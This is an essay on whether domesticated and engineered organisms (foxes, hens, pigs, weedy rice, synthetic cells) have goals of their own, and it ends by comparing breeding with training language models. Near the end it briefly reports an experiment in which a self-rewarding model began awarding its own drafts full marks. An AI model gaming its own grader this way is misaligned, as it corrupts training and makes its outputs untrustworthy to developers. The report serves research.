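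Archaeologists can follow this change because the two kinds of ear leave different marks. A grain that drops by itself leaves a smooth scar on the piece of stalk below it, while a grain torn off by threshing leaves a rough scar. Experiments with wild wheat suggested that harvesting with sickles could make the non-shedding type standard within a couple of centuries, but charred remains from the Near East suggest the change took much longer, perhaps two thousand years or more. Early farmers may have weakened the selection by cutting their crops before they were fully ripe, or by topping up their seed from wild stands.

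The slow pace is evidence that farmers didn't plan the change, since people who wanted non-shedding wheat and recognized it could have sped up the process by saving seed only from those plants. It isn't proof, because some farmers may have tried and failed. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon took the opposite view, that bread grain was the product of human research and intelligence. Spengler and colleagues point out that ordinary language fits his view, since people say that someone domesticated a crop rather than that the crop evolved domestication traits. They also distinguish growing a plant from domesticating it, because people can cultivate a plant that never evolves such traits.

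### Wolves that came to camp

Wolves became dogs about 10,000 to 15,000 years ago, according to UMass Chan Medical School (2022), though some researchers put the change earlier. In one of the two main accounts of how it started, wolves largely domesticated themselves, because those that could tolerate feeding near people got more to eat. In the other, people took wolf pups from their dens, raised them, and kept the ones that stayed manageable as adults.

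The National Academy of Sciences volume describes the cat as nearly the only domestic animal that started by selecting itself, around the rodents and refuse of early farming villages. Many researchers now think dogs began in a similar way. Some of the strongest signs of selection separating dogs from wolves are in genes for digesting starch, which is much easier to explain by a diet of human leftovers than by people choosing pups. But that selection could have happened after people began keeping wolves for other reasons, so it doesn't settle how domestication started.

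On the scavenging account, nobody had an aim for the wolves at first, and the criterion was whether they could live off a human settlement. On the pup-raising account, people wanted an animal they could live with, and the criterion was which wolves they tolerated. Either way, the animals became tame enough for later people to put to work. The two accounts are compatible. Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, argues that even if people had set out to tame wolves, natural selection would have continued in the animals' new surroundings.

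### The Novosibirsk foxes

Trut mainly describes an experiment in which the selectors wrote down their criterion. Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist, wanted to know why domestic animals of many species share features such as patchy coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Biologists call these features the domestication syndrome. Belyaev suspected that they were side effects of selection for tameness, and in 1959 he began testing the idea in Siberia on silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox.

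He started with 30 males and 100 vixens, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Once a month, starting when each pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months, the team sorted the foxes into three classes. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle class put up with handling, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined at people. The team bred only from the tamest, in later years about 20% of the females and no more than 4 or 5% of the males. They didn't train the foxes, because they wanted any tameness to come from the genes.

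In the sixth generation, Belyaev's team had to add a class above the top one for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. These "elite" foxes made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70 to 80% after about forty years. Belyaev wanted to test a theory, and he selected foxes by how they reacted to a human hand. He got foxes that seek human company but are not gentle in general. When experimenters tested pups in groups, the pups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's attention.

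The foxes changed in other ways too. After 12 generations, the level of certain stress hormones in their blood was little more than half that of other farmed foxes, and it later halved again. Pups began to show fear at nine weeks or later instead of six. These changes may be part of how a fox becomes tame. The changes in appearance are more puzzling. White patches, including a star on the face, appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and rolled tails, and later by shorter legs and misaligned jaws. Most of these traits remained rare, occurring in a few foxes per hundred to a few per ten thousand.

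Belyaev thought that genes which regulate behaviour also regulate how an embryo develops. His team found that the gene behind the white star delays the movement of young pigment cells through the embryo by about two days. Some of the late cells may die, which would leave a patch of skin without colour. The team also hoped for foxes that would breed twice a year, which fur farmers had wanted for decades, but no pup from an out-of-season mating survived to adulthood.

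Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, argue that many of these traits existed before the experiment. They trace the foxes to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had farmed foxes since the 1880s and bred some for white spots. In 1928 a fur-trade promoter supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia. A photograph shows an adult Canadian farm fox with white markings, a floppy ear and little fear of its handlers.

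Belyaev's selection could still have made old traits more common. Lord and colleagues compare the published rates in the selected foxes and in unselected ones:

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The first two differences look large, but the original reports gave no tests of statistical significance, and traits can become common by chance when few animals breed. Trut had ruled out inbreeding because the team regularly brought in foxes from other farms, but chance can make a trait common without much inbreeding. Nobody had reported whether, among the selected foxes, the tamer ones were more likely to have white patches. In rats bred for tameness, genetic mapping showed that white spots and low fear are not associated. A curled tail may not be a separate trait, since foxes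 lift their tails when excited.

Lord and colleagues also raise the possibility that Belyaev's team selected for doglike features without meaning to. The team knew which features his theory predicted and could see them while scoring the foxes, so they may have scored doglike foxes more generously or bred from them more often. If so, the criterion they applied differed slightly from the one they wrote down, and some of the side effects came from what Darwin called unconscious selection.

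Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accept some of these points about the foxes' origins but think the critics' test for a domestication trait is too strict and excludes features that nearly all domestic animals share. Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that tameness is the only trait clearly common to all domestic animals, and that it is common to them because it is part of what people mean by "domestic". The critics have the stronger argument so far, since a theory that other traits come with tameness needs evidence that these traits occur together. Both sides agree that selection made the foxes tamer.

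### Hens in shared cages

The main uncertainty about the foxes is side effects, but with laying hens, a sensible-looking criterion can work against the breeder's aim. An egg farmer who wants more eggs per cage might breed from the hens that lay the most. But hens in crowded cages peck each other, sometimes to death, and a hen may lay well partly because she keeps the others from the food.

Suppose four hens in one cage lay 250 eggs each, while in another cage a bully lays 280 and her three cagemates lay 150 each. A breeder who picks the hen that lays the most will choose the bully, and her daughters may be bullies too. Comparing whole cages would instead lead the breeder to choose the first cage, which produced 1,000 eggs to the other's 730.

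William Muir, an American animal geneticist, tried the second method on White Leghorns from 1982. He housed each family of hens with the same father in one cage, and kept or rejected the whole family (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). His aim was a hen that could live well in a shared cage. A companion paper with the same main title (Craig and Muir 1996) gives the criterion as the survival and egg production of a bird's relatives as a group. Yearly deaths in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth.

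Muir compared the hens he bred by selecting whole cages with an unselected line, which he kept in single cages. The experiment shows that selecting whole cages can greatly reduce deaths within a few generations. It doesn't measure how badly selecting single hens would have done under the same conditions, although popular accounts often present it as a contest between the best cages and the best hens. Selecting single hens is expected to do worse because a bully's egg count includes the effects of what she does to the others.

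Muir also didn't need to know why the hens in a good cage survived. They might have been less aggressive, calmer under stress, or better at getting out of the way. Any of these traits would have passed his test, but each would have changed the hens in a different way.

### What a breed name predicts

People often buy a pedigree dog for its breed's character, but modern breeders select mainly for looks and pedigree. In *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes*, Morrill and colleagues measured how much these dogs differ in behaviour as a result.

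In one study, owners answered up to 117 questions about their dogs, covering 18,385 dogs, about half of them purebred. The researchers also sequenced DNA from 2,155 dogs. They used the owners' answers to calculate eight scores, including friendliness to people and "biddability", or how readily a dog responds to human direction. In purebred dogs, breed explained about 9% of the variation in behaviour. Its effect on the physical traits that distinguish breeds was about five times as large.

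A dog's breed gives a buyer some information about its behaviour. Owners' reports placed 40% of golden retrievers in the friendliest quarter of dogs, compared with 22% of mixed-breed dogs. But no behaviour was exclusive to one breed. Labradors were the breed least inclined to howl, yet 8% of them howled at least sometimes. The American Kennel Club describes every breed in three words, such as "friendly, curious, merry" for the beagle. Breeds that shared a word did not differ noticeably from the others in behaviour, except that the "charming" breeds were less interested in toys.

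Owners' answers could reflect what they expect of a breed. Pedigree dogs share their breed's looks and reputation as well as its genes. To separate the effects of genes from those of reputation, Morrill and colleagues studied dogs with less than 45% of their ancestry from any one breed. When more than 26,000 people guessed the breeds in such dogs in an online test, their guesses covered only about a fifth of each dog's ancestry on average, so owners' stereotypes should have had little influence. Border collie ancestry still made these dogs slightly more biddable, but Labrador ancestry had no significant effect on how friendly they were to people.

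Later research supports caution about predicting a dog's behaviour from its genes. In *Genetic testing predicts appearance but not behavior in dogs*, Lord, Sohrab and colleagues (2025) studied more than 3,000 dogs to test whether gene variants that earlier studies had linked to behaviour could predict it. None did, though the researchers found strong genetic links to height, leg length and ear shape. They think the earlier studies erred by using a breed's average behaviour instead of each dog's own. Related breeds share many variants, so a variant common in herding breeds can seem to affect trainability even if it has no effect.

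*Genome-Wide Association Studies Reveal Neurological Genes for Dog Herding, Predation, Temperament* (2021) cites a mean heritability among breeds of 0.51 for 14 behavioural traits, which seems to mean that genes account for about half the differences. This figure doesn't conflict with breed being a poor guide to a single dog, because averaging hides how much dogs of the same breed vary.

The surveys asked owners about their pets, not about how a dog handles sheep, so these results don't show that shepherds failed to breed a herding dog. Herding breeds as a group were more biddable than other dogs, and retrieving was the most heritable behaviour in the survey, at about 53%. *You talkin' to me?* (2024) also suggests that selection for particular kinds of work affected how sensitive dogs are to human speech.

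Elinor Karlsson, the senior researcher on the 2022 survey, told UMass Chan Medical School that behaviour is hard to breed for because it depends on many genes and on a dog's experiences. The foxes show that it is possible, at least for breeders who test every animal for one kind of behaviour and reject nearly all the males. Most pedigree breeders have never done this, and have instead selected mainly for looks and got dogs that differ mainly in looks.

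### Friendly foxes in two countries

These cases show that a breeder's aim is poor evidence of what an animal is like. The selection criterion is better evidence, but only of what an animal had to do to be selected. Animals can meet the same criterion for different reasons, so finding out what an animal wants requires studying the animal itself.

A trait that breeders didn't intend doesn't necessarily reflect a goal of the animal's own. A white star on a fox's face, for example, was unintended but isn't a goal. Pecking in hens was also unintended, and although it is a behaviour, we can't tell from that alone what the hen is trying to do. Many researchers think that hens which pull out each other's feathers are misdirecting their foraging. If so, they aren't trying to hurt their cagemates.

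The opposite inference, that a trait is borrowed because people intended it, is no more reliable, and the foxes' history is a good test of it. Lord and colleagues found that the farm foxes of Prince Edward Island were unusually friendly, but found no record of anyone breeding them for friendliness. Fox farmers of the time noticed that docile animals bred better in captivity, so friendliness may have spread without anybody choosing it. Belyaev then selected for friendliness on purpose in foxes descended from these animals.

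The foxes' history is a real counterpart to the case of the shepherds who began breeding to a written standard. If a breeder's intention decided whose goal it was, the foxes' wish for company would have been their own in Canada and their breeders' in Siberia. Belyaev's selection made friendly foxes far more common and probably made them more eager for company. But some of the foxes had already inherited a liking for people, and it remained their own when he began selecting for it.

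## What happens when human control is relaxed

Some of Belyaev's foxes already liked people before he began selecting them for it. What an organism does after people stop controlling it can also help show whose goals it has. A stone stops being a paperweight when nobody wants papers held down, because its function came entirely from the people who used it. If a farm animal's goals also came entirely from people, one might expect them to lapse when people stop directing the animal.

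If a behavior persists after human control is relaxed, that doesn't prove that its goal is the organism's own. An animal might keep doing what breeders wanted just because it inherited the machinery to do it. The disappearance of the behavior also proves little, since a trait can vanish from a population simply because it hinders survival or reproduction.

People can relax control by leaving living animals alone, which lets them see what those animals do without direction. They can also stop choosing which animals reproduce, but this shows what later generations become and reveals much less about any individual's goals.

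### Farm pigs in a wood

In 1978 researchers put a small population of domestic pigs in an enclosure near Edinburgh with woodland and bog. *The behaviour of pigs in a semi-natural environment* (Stolba and Wood-Gush, 1989) describes what 13 groups of these pigs did over three and a half years. A typical group had a boar, four sows, and a young male and female. The researchers provided food but otherwise handled the pigs as little as possible, and let each sow and her piglets determine when weaning happened. The pigs showed most of the behaviour of European wild boar.

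This is hard to reconcile with Callicott's early remark that one might almost as well talk about the natural behaviour of tables. People had bred the pigs' ancestors for thousands of years, yet the pigs still showed most of the wild repertoire once they were in a wood. But the study doesn't test his prediction that most released livestock would starve, because the researchers kept feeding the pigs.

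According to *The effect of bedding on the behaviour and welfare of pigs*, which cites Stolba and Wood-Gush, pigs with plenty of room can spend more than half the daytime foraging and exploring, even when they have had all the food they need. Farmers have no obvious reason to want this, since digging uses energy that could have gone into meat.

A sceptic could say that the pigs are like the music box, still running the old routines of wild boar. A pig that has eaten its fill might root from habit, like a rat that fails Dickinson's test, or it might want something besides food, such as to find out what is under the leaves. One could test this by seeing whether a full pig loses interest in ground it has already searched and moves on to fresh ground.

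Either way, the rooting did not come from breeders, so the pigs are evidence that a farm animal has drives besides the ones its breeders wanted. They don't show what happens to a trait that people favoured. Crops are better evidence for that.

### Rice that escaped the harvest

Early farmers changed cereals by sowing grain that had stayed on the stalk. Weedy rice has evolved in the opposite direction. It drops its seed before or during the harvest, and the seed can lie dormant in the soil until spring. It grows in paddies around the world, and competition from it can cut a farmer's yield by up to half, according to *Red pericarp trait, common to weedy rice, contributes to freezing tolerance* (Nishikata, Imaizumi and Tanaka, 2026).

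Weedy rice descended from cultivated rice on many separate occasions. Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Diverse genetic mechanisms underlie worldwide convergent rice feralization*, sequenced 524 samples of weedy rice from 16 countries and compared them with 426 cultivated varieties and 53 samples of wild rice. None of the weeds had wild rice as its closest relative, although some in South and Southeast Asia had also crossed with it.

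Some weedy lines split from the crop perhaps two thousand years ago, and others are very recent. Of 75 samples from southern China, 27 were closest to Nanjing 11, a commercial variety that breeders produced in about 1980. A modern variety can evidently give rise to a weed within a few decades.

The weeds mostly became weedy through new genetic changes rather than by undoing those of domestication, even though they look as if they have reverted. Qiu and colleagues identified the parts of the genome where weeds differ most from their crop ancestors and checked how many of these had also changed during domestication. The overlap was only 2.1% in weeds from *japonica*, one of the two main types of rice. In weeds from *indica*, the other type, it averaged 7.6% outside South and Southeast Asia.

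Seed colour in rice shows why a trait that people removed might come back. Wild rice has a red seed coat, and most modern rice is white because farmers favoured a small deletion in one gene. Weedy rice is usually red again. Nishikata and colleagues studied a white Japanese variety into which breeders had crossed the two genes needed for a red coat. The red seeds still sprouted too early and didn't survive the winter in the field, so the coat doesn't give them the weed's deep dormancy. But they withstood freezing better than the white seeds, which could help a seed that does stay dormant.

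Feral crops also keep some of the traits people bred into them. *Genetic variation and possible origins of weedy rice found in California* notes that they typically retain the ability to thrive in a crowded, managed field. *Genomic divergence during feralization reveals both conserved and distinct mechanisms* reports that some weedy rice in Japan got its short stature from cultivated rice, and this makes the weed harder for farmers to tell apart from the crop.

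People still exert selection on weedy rice, even though they no longer want it. By pulling up the plants that look like weeds, they favour the ones that don't. This is another case of unconscious selection, with a result opposite to what the selectors intend.

A similar mixture appears in *Brassica rapa*, the species that includes the turnip. *Genetic and Morphological Diversity in Spontaneous Populations of Brassica rapa* reports that feral plants in France and Slovenia had roots more like those of wild plants but kept a growth habit like the crop's. A big, colourful root may take more resources than a plant can easily supply when nobody waters or fertilizes it.

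Holding on to ripe grain suited farmers, and the trait disappeared in plants that had to sow themselves. This loss would be expected whether the trait served only the farmers' purpose or also the plant's reproduction, because it helped the crop reproduce only while people carried the grain home and sowed it. By contrast, a rice plant takes up water and turns its leaves to the light whether it is a crop or a weed.

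### Bacteria that stop glowing

Engineered bacteria can stop serving a human purpose within days. In *Designing and engineering evolutionary robust genetic circuits*, Sleight, Bartley and colleagues (2010) gave the gut bacterium *E. coli* a circuit, a set of genes that work together, which made the cells glow green when a certain chemical was present. They grew nine populations with the chemical and did nothing to favour the cells that glowed.

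The glow had fallen to about 30% of its original level after 10 generations and was gone by 20. All nine populations had lost the same piece of DNA, which lay between two identical sequences. Cells sometimes skip from one such sequence to the other when they copy their DNA.

The team rebuilt the circuit in several ways to find out what made it last. They measured its half-life, the number of generations before the glow dropped by half.

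| Version of the circuit | Half-life in generations |
|---|---|
| Original | 7 |
| No repeated sequence, similar glow | 17 |
| No repeated sequence, about a quarter of the glow | 125 |

Removing the repeat made the circuit break less often. Dimming the glow made an intact circuit less of a handicap, because the cell used less energy and material making a protein that doesn't help it. When the researchers left out the chemical that switches on the original circuit, the populations could still produce about half the original glow after 300 generations.

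A modest handicap is enough because it compounds. Suppose a working circuit slows a cell's growth by 20%. Each time the broken cells double, the working cells multiply by only 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The ratio of broken to working cells therefore rises by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.74, or about 1.15. If one cell in 100,000 is broken at the start, the two kinds are equally common after *n* doublings, where

2^(0.2*n*) = 100,000

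This gives an *n* of about 83. After another 83 doublings, only about one cell in 100,000 would still have a working circuit. The same sum for other handicaps gives:

| Slower growth from a working circuit | Rise in the ratio per doubling | Doublings until half the cells are broken |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | × 1.04 | 332 |
| 10% | × 1.07 | 166 |
| 20% | × 1.15 | 83 |
| 40% | × 1.32 | 42 |

Broken cells should take over a little sooner, since new ones keep appearing. Sleight's original circuit failed much sooner because its repeated sequence made breakages so common.

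Radde, Mortensen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the burden of hundreds of BioBricks defines an evolutionary limit*, measured this handicap for 301 pieces of engineered DNA, of the standardized kind Preston meant when he wrote about genomes assembled from bio-bricks. They were confident that 59 of them slowed the growth of *E. coli*. None clearly slowed it by more than about 45%, which fits their simulations. If a circuit slowed growth much more than that, cells with broken copies would usually outnumber those with working ones before anyone could grow enough cells to check it. People can therefore write some functions into a bacterium's DNA that they can't get a population of bacteria to keep performing.

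Sleight and colleagues also tried making the cells need the circuit. They added a gene for antibiotic resistance and put the antibiotic in the food, hoping that cells with a broken circuit would die. The circuit's half-life barely changed, from 71 generations to 78, which could be chance. Some cells had apparently become resistant through mutations elsewhere in their DNA. These cells met the criterion for selection without achieving its purpose, like the bully hen that lays the most eggs.

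The glow disappeared because cells that didn't glow outcompeted the descendants of those that did, not because any cell with an intact circuit stopped glowing. This loss supports what the self-maintenance view implies about insulin-producing bacteria, that a cell would be better off if it stopped making the product. Sleight and colleagues add that bacteria also lose genes from their own chromosomes when nothing selects for them. Nobody engineered those genes, so although the glow looks like a purpose that belonged only to its makers, its disappearance can't show that it was.

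### A copied genome and a smaller one

The green glow was a small addition to an ordinary bacterium. The 2010 cell that Holm discussed, JCVI-syn1.0 from the J. Craig Venter Institute, had an entirely synthetic genome of about 1.1 million base pairs, or "letters" of DNA. According to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, the researchers assembled this chromosome in yeast and put it into a living cell of a related species, *Mycoplasma capricolum*. That cell supplied the membrane and the machinery that reads DNA and makes proteins, and its descendants then built their own from the new instructions.

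Goldraij (2024), in *The nature of proper functions in the products of synthetic biology*, applies Millikan's distinction between direct and derived functions to this cell. Its genes are copies of ones that helped earlier bacteria survive. The copying went through a computer file, but any change in the original sequence would have shown up in the copy, which is one of Millikan's requirements. So the genes keep their direct functions. They also have derived functions, because researchers put them there to reproduce the natural genome.

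In this cell the two coincide, because the researchers wanted each gene to do what it had always done. Goldraij points out that a biologist who didn't know where the cell came from would take it for an ordinary *Mycoplasma* and see only the direct functions. But the cell as a whole was the first of its kind, so on this reading its function as an artifact comes only from its makers' intentions.

That seems a fair use of Millikan's theory, but the derived functions explain very little here. The researchers' intention explains why this copy exists, but we need the history to explain what its parts do. If the researchers had lost interest the day after the cell first divided, every gene would have gone on doing the same job.

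The institute's next project separated the two more clearly. Researchers wanted the smallest genome a cell could live on. They first designed one from what biologists knew about each gene, but it didn't produce a living cell. They then disrupted the genes of JCVI-syn1.0 to see which ones it could live without, and removed as many of those as they could. When they published the result, they couldn't fully specify what 149 of the remaining genes did, according to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*.

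The makers' only aim for those 149 genes was that the cell should live. Nobody had a particular job in mind for them, so no designer chose what each gene does. The cell is the real version of the stripped-down one that Basl and Sandler discuss, and its designers understood it less well than a clockmaker understands a clock.

The minimal cell's small genome slowed its growth. *Trimming the genomic fat* gives its doubling time as about three hours, compared with one hour for JCVI-syn1.0. In *Evolution of a minimal cell*, Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues (2023) let a slightly improved version of the minimal cell, with 493 genes, and JCVI-syn1.0, with 901, evolve for 2,000 generations. They kept moving samples to fresh food but didn't pick out the better cells.

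The minimal cell started with 53% lower fitness than the fuller cell in direct competition. After 300 days, its fitness had risen to 0.998, where 1 is the fuller cell's starting fitness. It adapted 39% faster than the fuller cell over the same period. The fuller cells nearly doubled in diameter, while the minimal ones stayed the same size.

One gene that changed was *ftsZ*, which helps control cell division. The minimal cell can live without it, but its designers had kept it because it made the cells easier to grow in the laboratory. Mutations in *ftsZ* spread repeatedly through the evolving populations under selection. When the researchers put one of these mutations, which shortens the protein, into the original minimal cell, it gave the cell a 14% advantage.

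The cells recovered because those that happened to grow faster left more descendants, not because they were trying to recover. The same was true of the bacteria that stopped glowing. But the experiment does show that the makers' plan determines little about a lineage once the cells are reproducing. The makers had aimed for a small genome, and the cells' descendants kept it small while becoming much better at growing, which had not been a goal of the makers.

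### Frog cells in new shapes

In 2020, Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Joshua Bongard introduced xenobots, organisms whose bodies they designed without changing the genes. They used skin and heart-muscle cells from embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. A computer program generated arrangements of the two kinds of cell and simulated how each arrangement would move. It kept those that did best at a task people had set, such as travelling across a surface, and varied them to make the next round. The researchers then built some of the best designs by hand from living cells. Each xenobot was less than a millimetre across.

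A xenobot of this kind lives for about a week on the yolk stored in its cells. It keeps crawling without being steered because its heart muscle contracts by itself and its shape turns the contractions into forward movement. Crawling gets it no food, and it has no nerve cells with which to represent a destination. Like the music box, it continues to do what its makers wanted after they stop controlling it, but that is no reason to think it wants to get anywhere.

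A xenobot also closes up when someone cuts it, although healing wasn't part of the task it was designed for. Frog cells were healing wounds long before anyone built xenobots from them. Selection in a computer produced the xenobot's body plan for a human purpose, but its cells' abilities come from the history of frogs. If anything is a candidate for the xenobot's own good, it is staying in one piece rather than moving.

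### Has anyone built an organism from scratch?

A de novo organism would have no ancestors, unlike frog cells and *Mycoplasma* genes. By late 2026 nobody had made one, although a team at the University of Minnesota had come closer than anyone before.

In July 2026 Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their colleagues announced SpudCell, a synthetic cell they had assembled from non-living chemicals. SpudCell takes in food, grows, copies its DNA and divides. Earlier synthetic cells could perform only individual tasks, according to Henderson's *This synthetic cell is a ‘meaningful’ step towards building life from scratch* (2026). The University of Minnesota's *World’s first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* reports that SpudCell's genome is 90,000 base pairs long, less than a tenth the length of JCVI-syn1.0's, and is split across seven pieces of DNA.

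The team also made a SpudCell variant that produced more of a protein involved in growth, and after five generations it had outcompeted the original. Its advantage was larger when food was scarce. A 2025 preprint, *Functional selection in a population of synthetic cells with a minimal metabolism*, had already described artificial cells designed for Darwinian evolution, with a small genome and a simple metabolism linked in a feedback loop.

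Guenot (2026), in *Scientists just created the most lifelike cell ever made in a lab*, reports that Adamala herself doesn't think SpudCell is alive. Researchers have to feed the cells and prompt them to grow and divide, according to Science News' *No, SpudCells aren’t alive*. A scientist who has since joined Adamala's research coalition told the magazine that the field is still "quite far from a working synthetic cell". An outside scientist quoted in Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) is more optimistic, and thinks the work isn't completely there yet but is getting close.

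Needing food from someone else doesn't disqualify SpudCell, since a newborn lamb needs it too. The more serious problem is that SpudCell can't yet maintain its own parts for more than a few generations, even while people look after it, whereas a fed lamb rebuilds its own tissues. Youmshajekian (2026), in *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*, reports that after five rounds of division only about 30% of the cells still have a complete genome, and suggests that the weak point may be the ribosome, the structure that builds a cell's proteins.

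Holm's Arto is still a thought experiment, but SpudCell helps somewhat with the puzzle about the first working protocell, whose parts would have no successful predecessors. By the fifth generation, SpudCell's growth protein was common because earlier cells that made more of it had left more offspring. On the selection account, this looks like the beginning of a function, even though engineers supplied the variant. Yet SpudCell's maker doesn't consider it alive, and hardly anyone would say it has goals.

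### Which views the results count against

The pigs count most clearly against Callicott's 1980 position, which he has since given up. They don't count against Katz's version, on which a thing's present characteristics have no bearing on whether it is an artifact, so nothing a pig did in a wood could show that it wasn't one. But if a pig would be an artifact whatever it did, calling it one gives us no reason to expect that it lacks goals of its own, and the argument depended on that inference.

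The selection account of function explains well why rice that nobody sows stops holding its grain and why a glow disappears when nothing favours it. If a useless circuit that burdened its host had stayed intact for thousands of generations, that would have been some evidence against the account. But it only explains why traits last, and leaves open what the pigs were trying to get when they dug.

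Dennett can easily accept all of this. On his view, people and natural selection are both designers, and when people relax their control, natural selection continues to shape the organisms. He never thought that derived goals were less real, so it doesn't count against him whether they persist or disappear. This is also a weakness, because it is hard to think of a result that would count against his view.

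The bacteria support the view that goals depend on self-maintenance, but the pigs are harder for it to explain. As this view predicts, cells did better without a circuit that did nothing to keep them going. But a pig that still roots for half the day when it has eaten everything it needs isn't obviously maintaining itself. A defender could say that rooting kept its ancestors alive, but the organizational account was meant to do without such history. The exercise may keep the pig healthy. If it doesn't, Nicholson's claim that an organism ultimately serves only its own organization fails to explain much of what the pig does.

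On Dretske's and Butlin's views, rice and bacteria had no goals to lose, because they don't learn in the required way. The pigs are harder to judge. Dretske wouldn't count a pig's first rooting as something it does for its own reasons, any more than the collie's first stalk. But after a year in the enclosure, the pig may have learned which ground is worth digging, and it would then have its own reasons for going there.

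## What the cases imply for AI systems

A pig that learns where to dig picks up habits that nobody chose for it. An AI system also learns, but its developers choose what it learns from and which results count as good. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, therefore looks like a clearer case of goals borrowed from people than any farm animal. It has no wild ancestors, and nobody would have built it without some use in mind.

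### Breeding a dog and training a model

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Developers set them in two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text and at each point assigns a probability to every word, or part of a word, that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable.

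The second stage includes reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a grader scores the attempt. The grader may be automatic tests or another model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The algorithm then changes the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. In one common version, the model answers the same question several times and the algorithm favours those answers that score above the group's average.

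| | Breeding a sheepdog | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Pups, through mutation and the reshuffling of genes | The text; there are no rival models | The attempts that one model makes |
| What changes | Which genes the next generation carries | One model's parameters | The same model's parameters |
| Who sets the criterion | Shepherds, by keeping some dogs and not others | Developers, who choose the text, and the people who wrote it | Developers, through a grader |
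| What the result needs to continue | Food and health, and people who breed from it | People who store the file and run it | People who store the file and run it |

Belyaev's team excluded the foxes that bit from breeding but didn't change them. By contrast, a training algorithm usually keeps a single model and alters it after each batch of attempts, so reinforcement learning is more like teaching a collie to lie down at a whistle than like breeding collies. The model's behaviour depends mostly on its own past, whereas a collie's stalking depends on its ancestors' past.

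Some methods are closer to breeding. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes RandOpt, which makes many random changes to a pretrained model, tests the variants and combines the predictions of those that do well. Theorists have also made the distinction between selection and learning less sharp. McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, treat selection as a way for a population to learn about its environment. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that evolutionary dynamics could plausibly operate inside a brain during one lifetime. So it probably doesn't matter much whether we call training selection or learning.

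Where the learning happens may matter more. A collie's brain changes itself when the dog gets a biscuit, whereas separate software run by the developers changes a model's parameters. Butlin treats similar changes in an image classifier as coming from within the system, because its makers designed it to change in response to feedback. Someone who thinks the system is only the parameters could reply that training changes it from outside.

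Breeders can choose only among the pups that are born, and reinforcement learning has a similar limit. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that the range of things a model tries determines which behaviours and motives training can reward or penalise. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, found that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours the model learned in pretraining, much as dog breeders worked largely with variants that wolves already had. A model's starting behaviours come from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and no developer chose those behaviours one by one.

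Developers can even let a model set the criterion for its own training. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, grade its own answers. After each answer, the software prompted the model for a reward from 0 to 9, without giving it a standard, and used that number to train it. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order, and got 60 somewhat different results. One model expressed love for the universe, one wrote like a party loyalist, and one had begun stating that its own draft deserved full marks.

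Zhong calls this a toy project, but it is a useful test of the view that a goal is borrowed if an outsider set the standard. The model produced the numbers itself, yet most people would hesitate to say that the party loyalist had found its own values, since small accidents early in a run probably decided which way it went. Setting its own criterion doesn't seem to be enough to give a system a goal of its own, though a system might still have one when someone else sets the criterion.

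The last row of the table may show the most important difference. A dog has to eat to stay alive, but no particular thing a model does keeps it in existence in this way. The model is a file that can sit on a disk for ten years and then work exactly as before, though whether people keep running it depends on whether it is useful to them.

### The parity argument

The sheepdog gives us an argument about AI that doesn't depend on how any model works:

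1. Shepherds helped to give the collie its drive to herd, because they wanted dogs that herd.
2. Herding is nevertheless one of the collie's own goals.
3. So the fact that people chose a goal isn't enough to make it derived.
4. So anyone who says that an AI system can't have goals of its own needs some other reason.

The second premise is the most open to attack. A critic could say that the collie's hunger and fear are its own, but that the herding still belongs to the shepherds. This view extends easily to AI. A dog has drives that no breeder put there, but everything a model does comes from training, so all of its apparent goals would be like the herding.

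But suppose breeders had also chosen the hunger. They may well have done something like this to meat chickens, since selecting for fast growth is likely to favour birds that eat more. A chicken with a bred appetite is still hungry, and it wants food. If breeders replaced the animal's drives with bred ones, one after another, there would be no obvious point at which the wants stopped being the animal's and became the breeder's.

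The critic might answer that the appetite is still the chicken's own because its body needs food, or because hunger feels like something. Those answers are reasonable, but they concede the argument because they rest on needs or feelings. The critic would have to say the same of a creature that nobody had bred.

We can test any further premise by imagining that a computer running a language model formed by chance in a swamp, like Kingma's swamplion. If real models lack goals because they don't maintain themselves, or because they feel nothing, then the swamp model lacks goals too, and the developers' role doesn't explain why. Someone who thinks the swamp model would have goals and the manufactured one wouldn't is still relying on human choice, and has to explain why human choice doesn't also deprive the collie of goals.

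The argument removes human origin as a reason to deny that AI systems have goals, but it doesn't show that any of them do. It applies equally to a spreadsheet, which lacks goals for other reasons. To draw a conclusion about a particular model from the collie, we need to know what gives the collie its goals and whether the model has that too. The five views disagree about this.

### What each view says about AI

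| View | Does a trained language model have goals of its own? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human choice makes artifacts (Katz, early Callicott) | No | People made it to serve a purpose |
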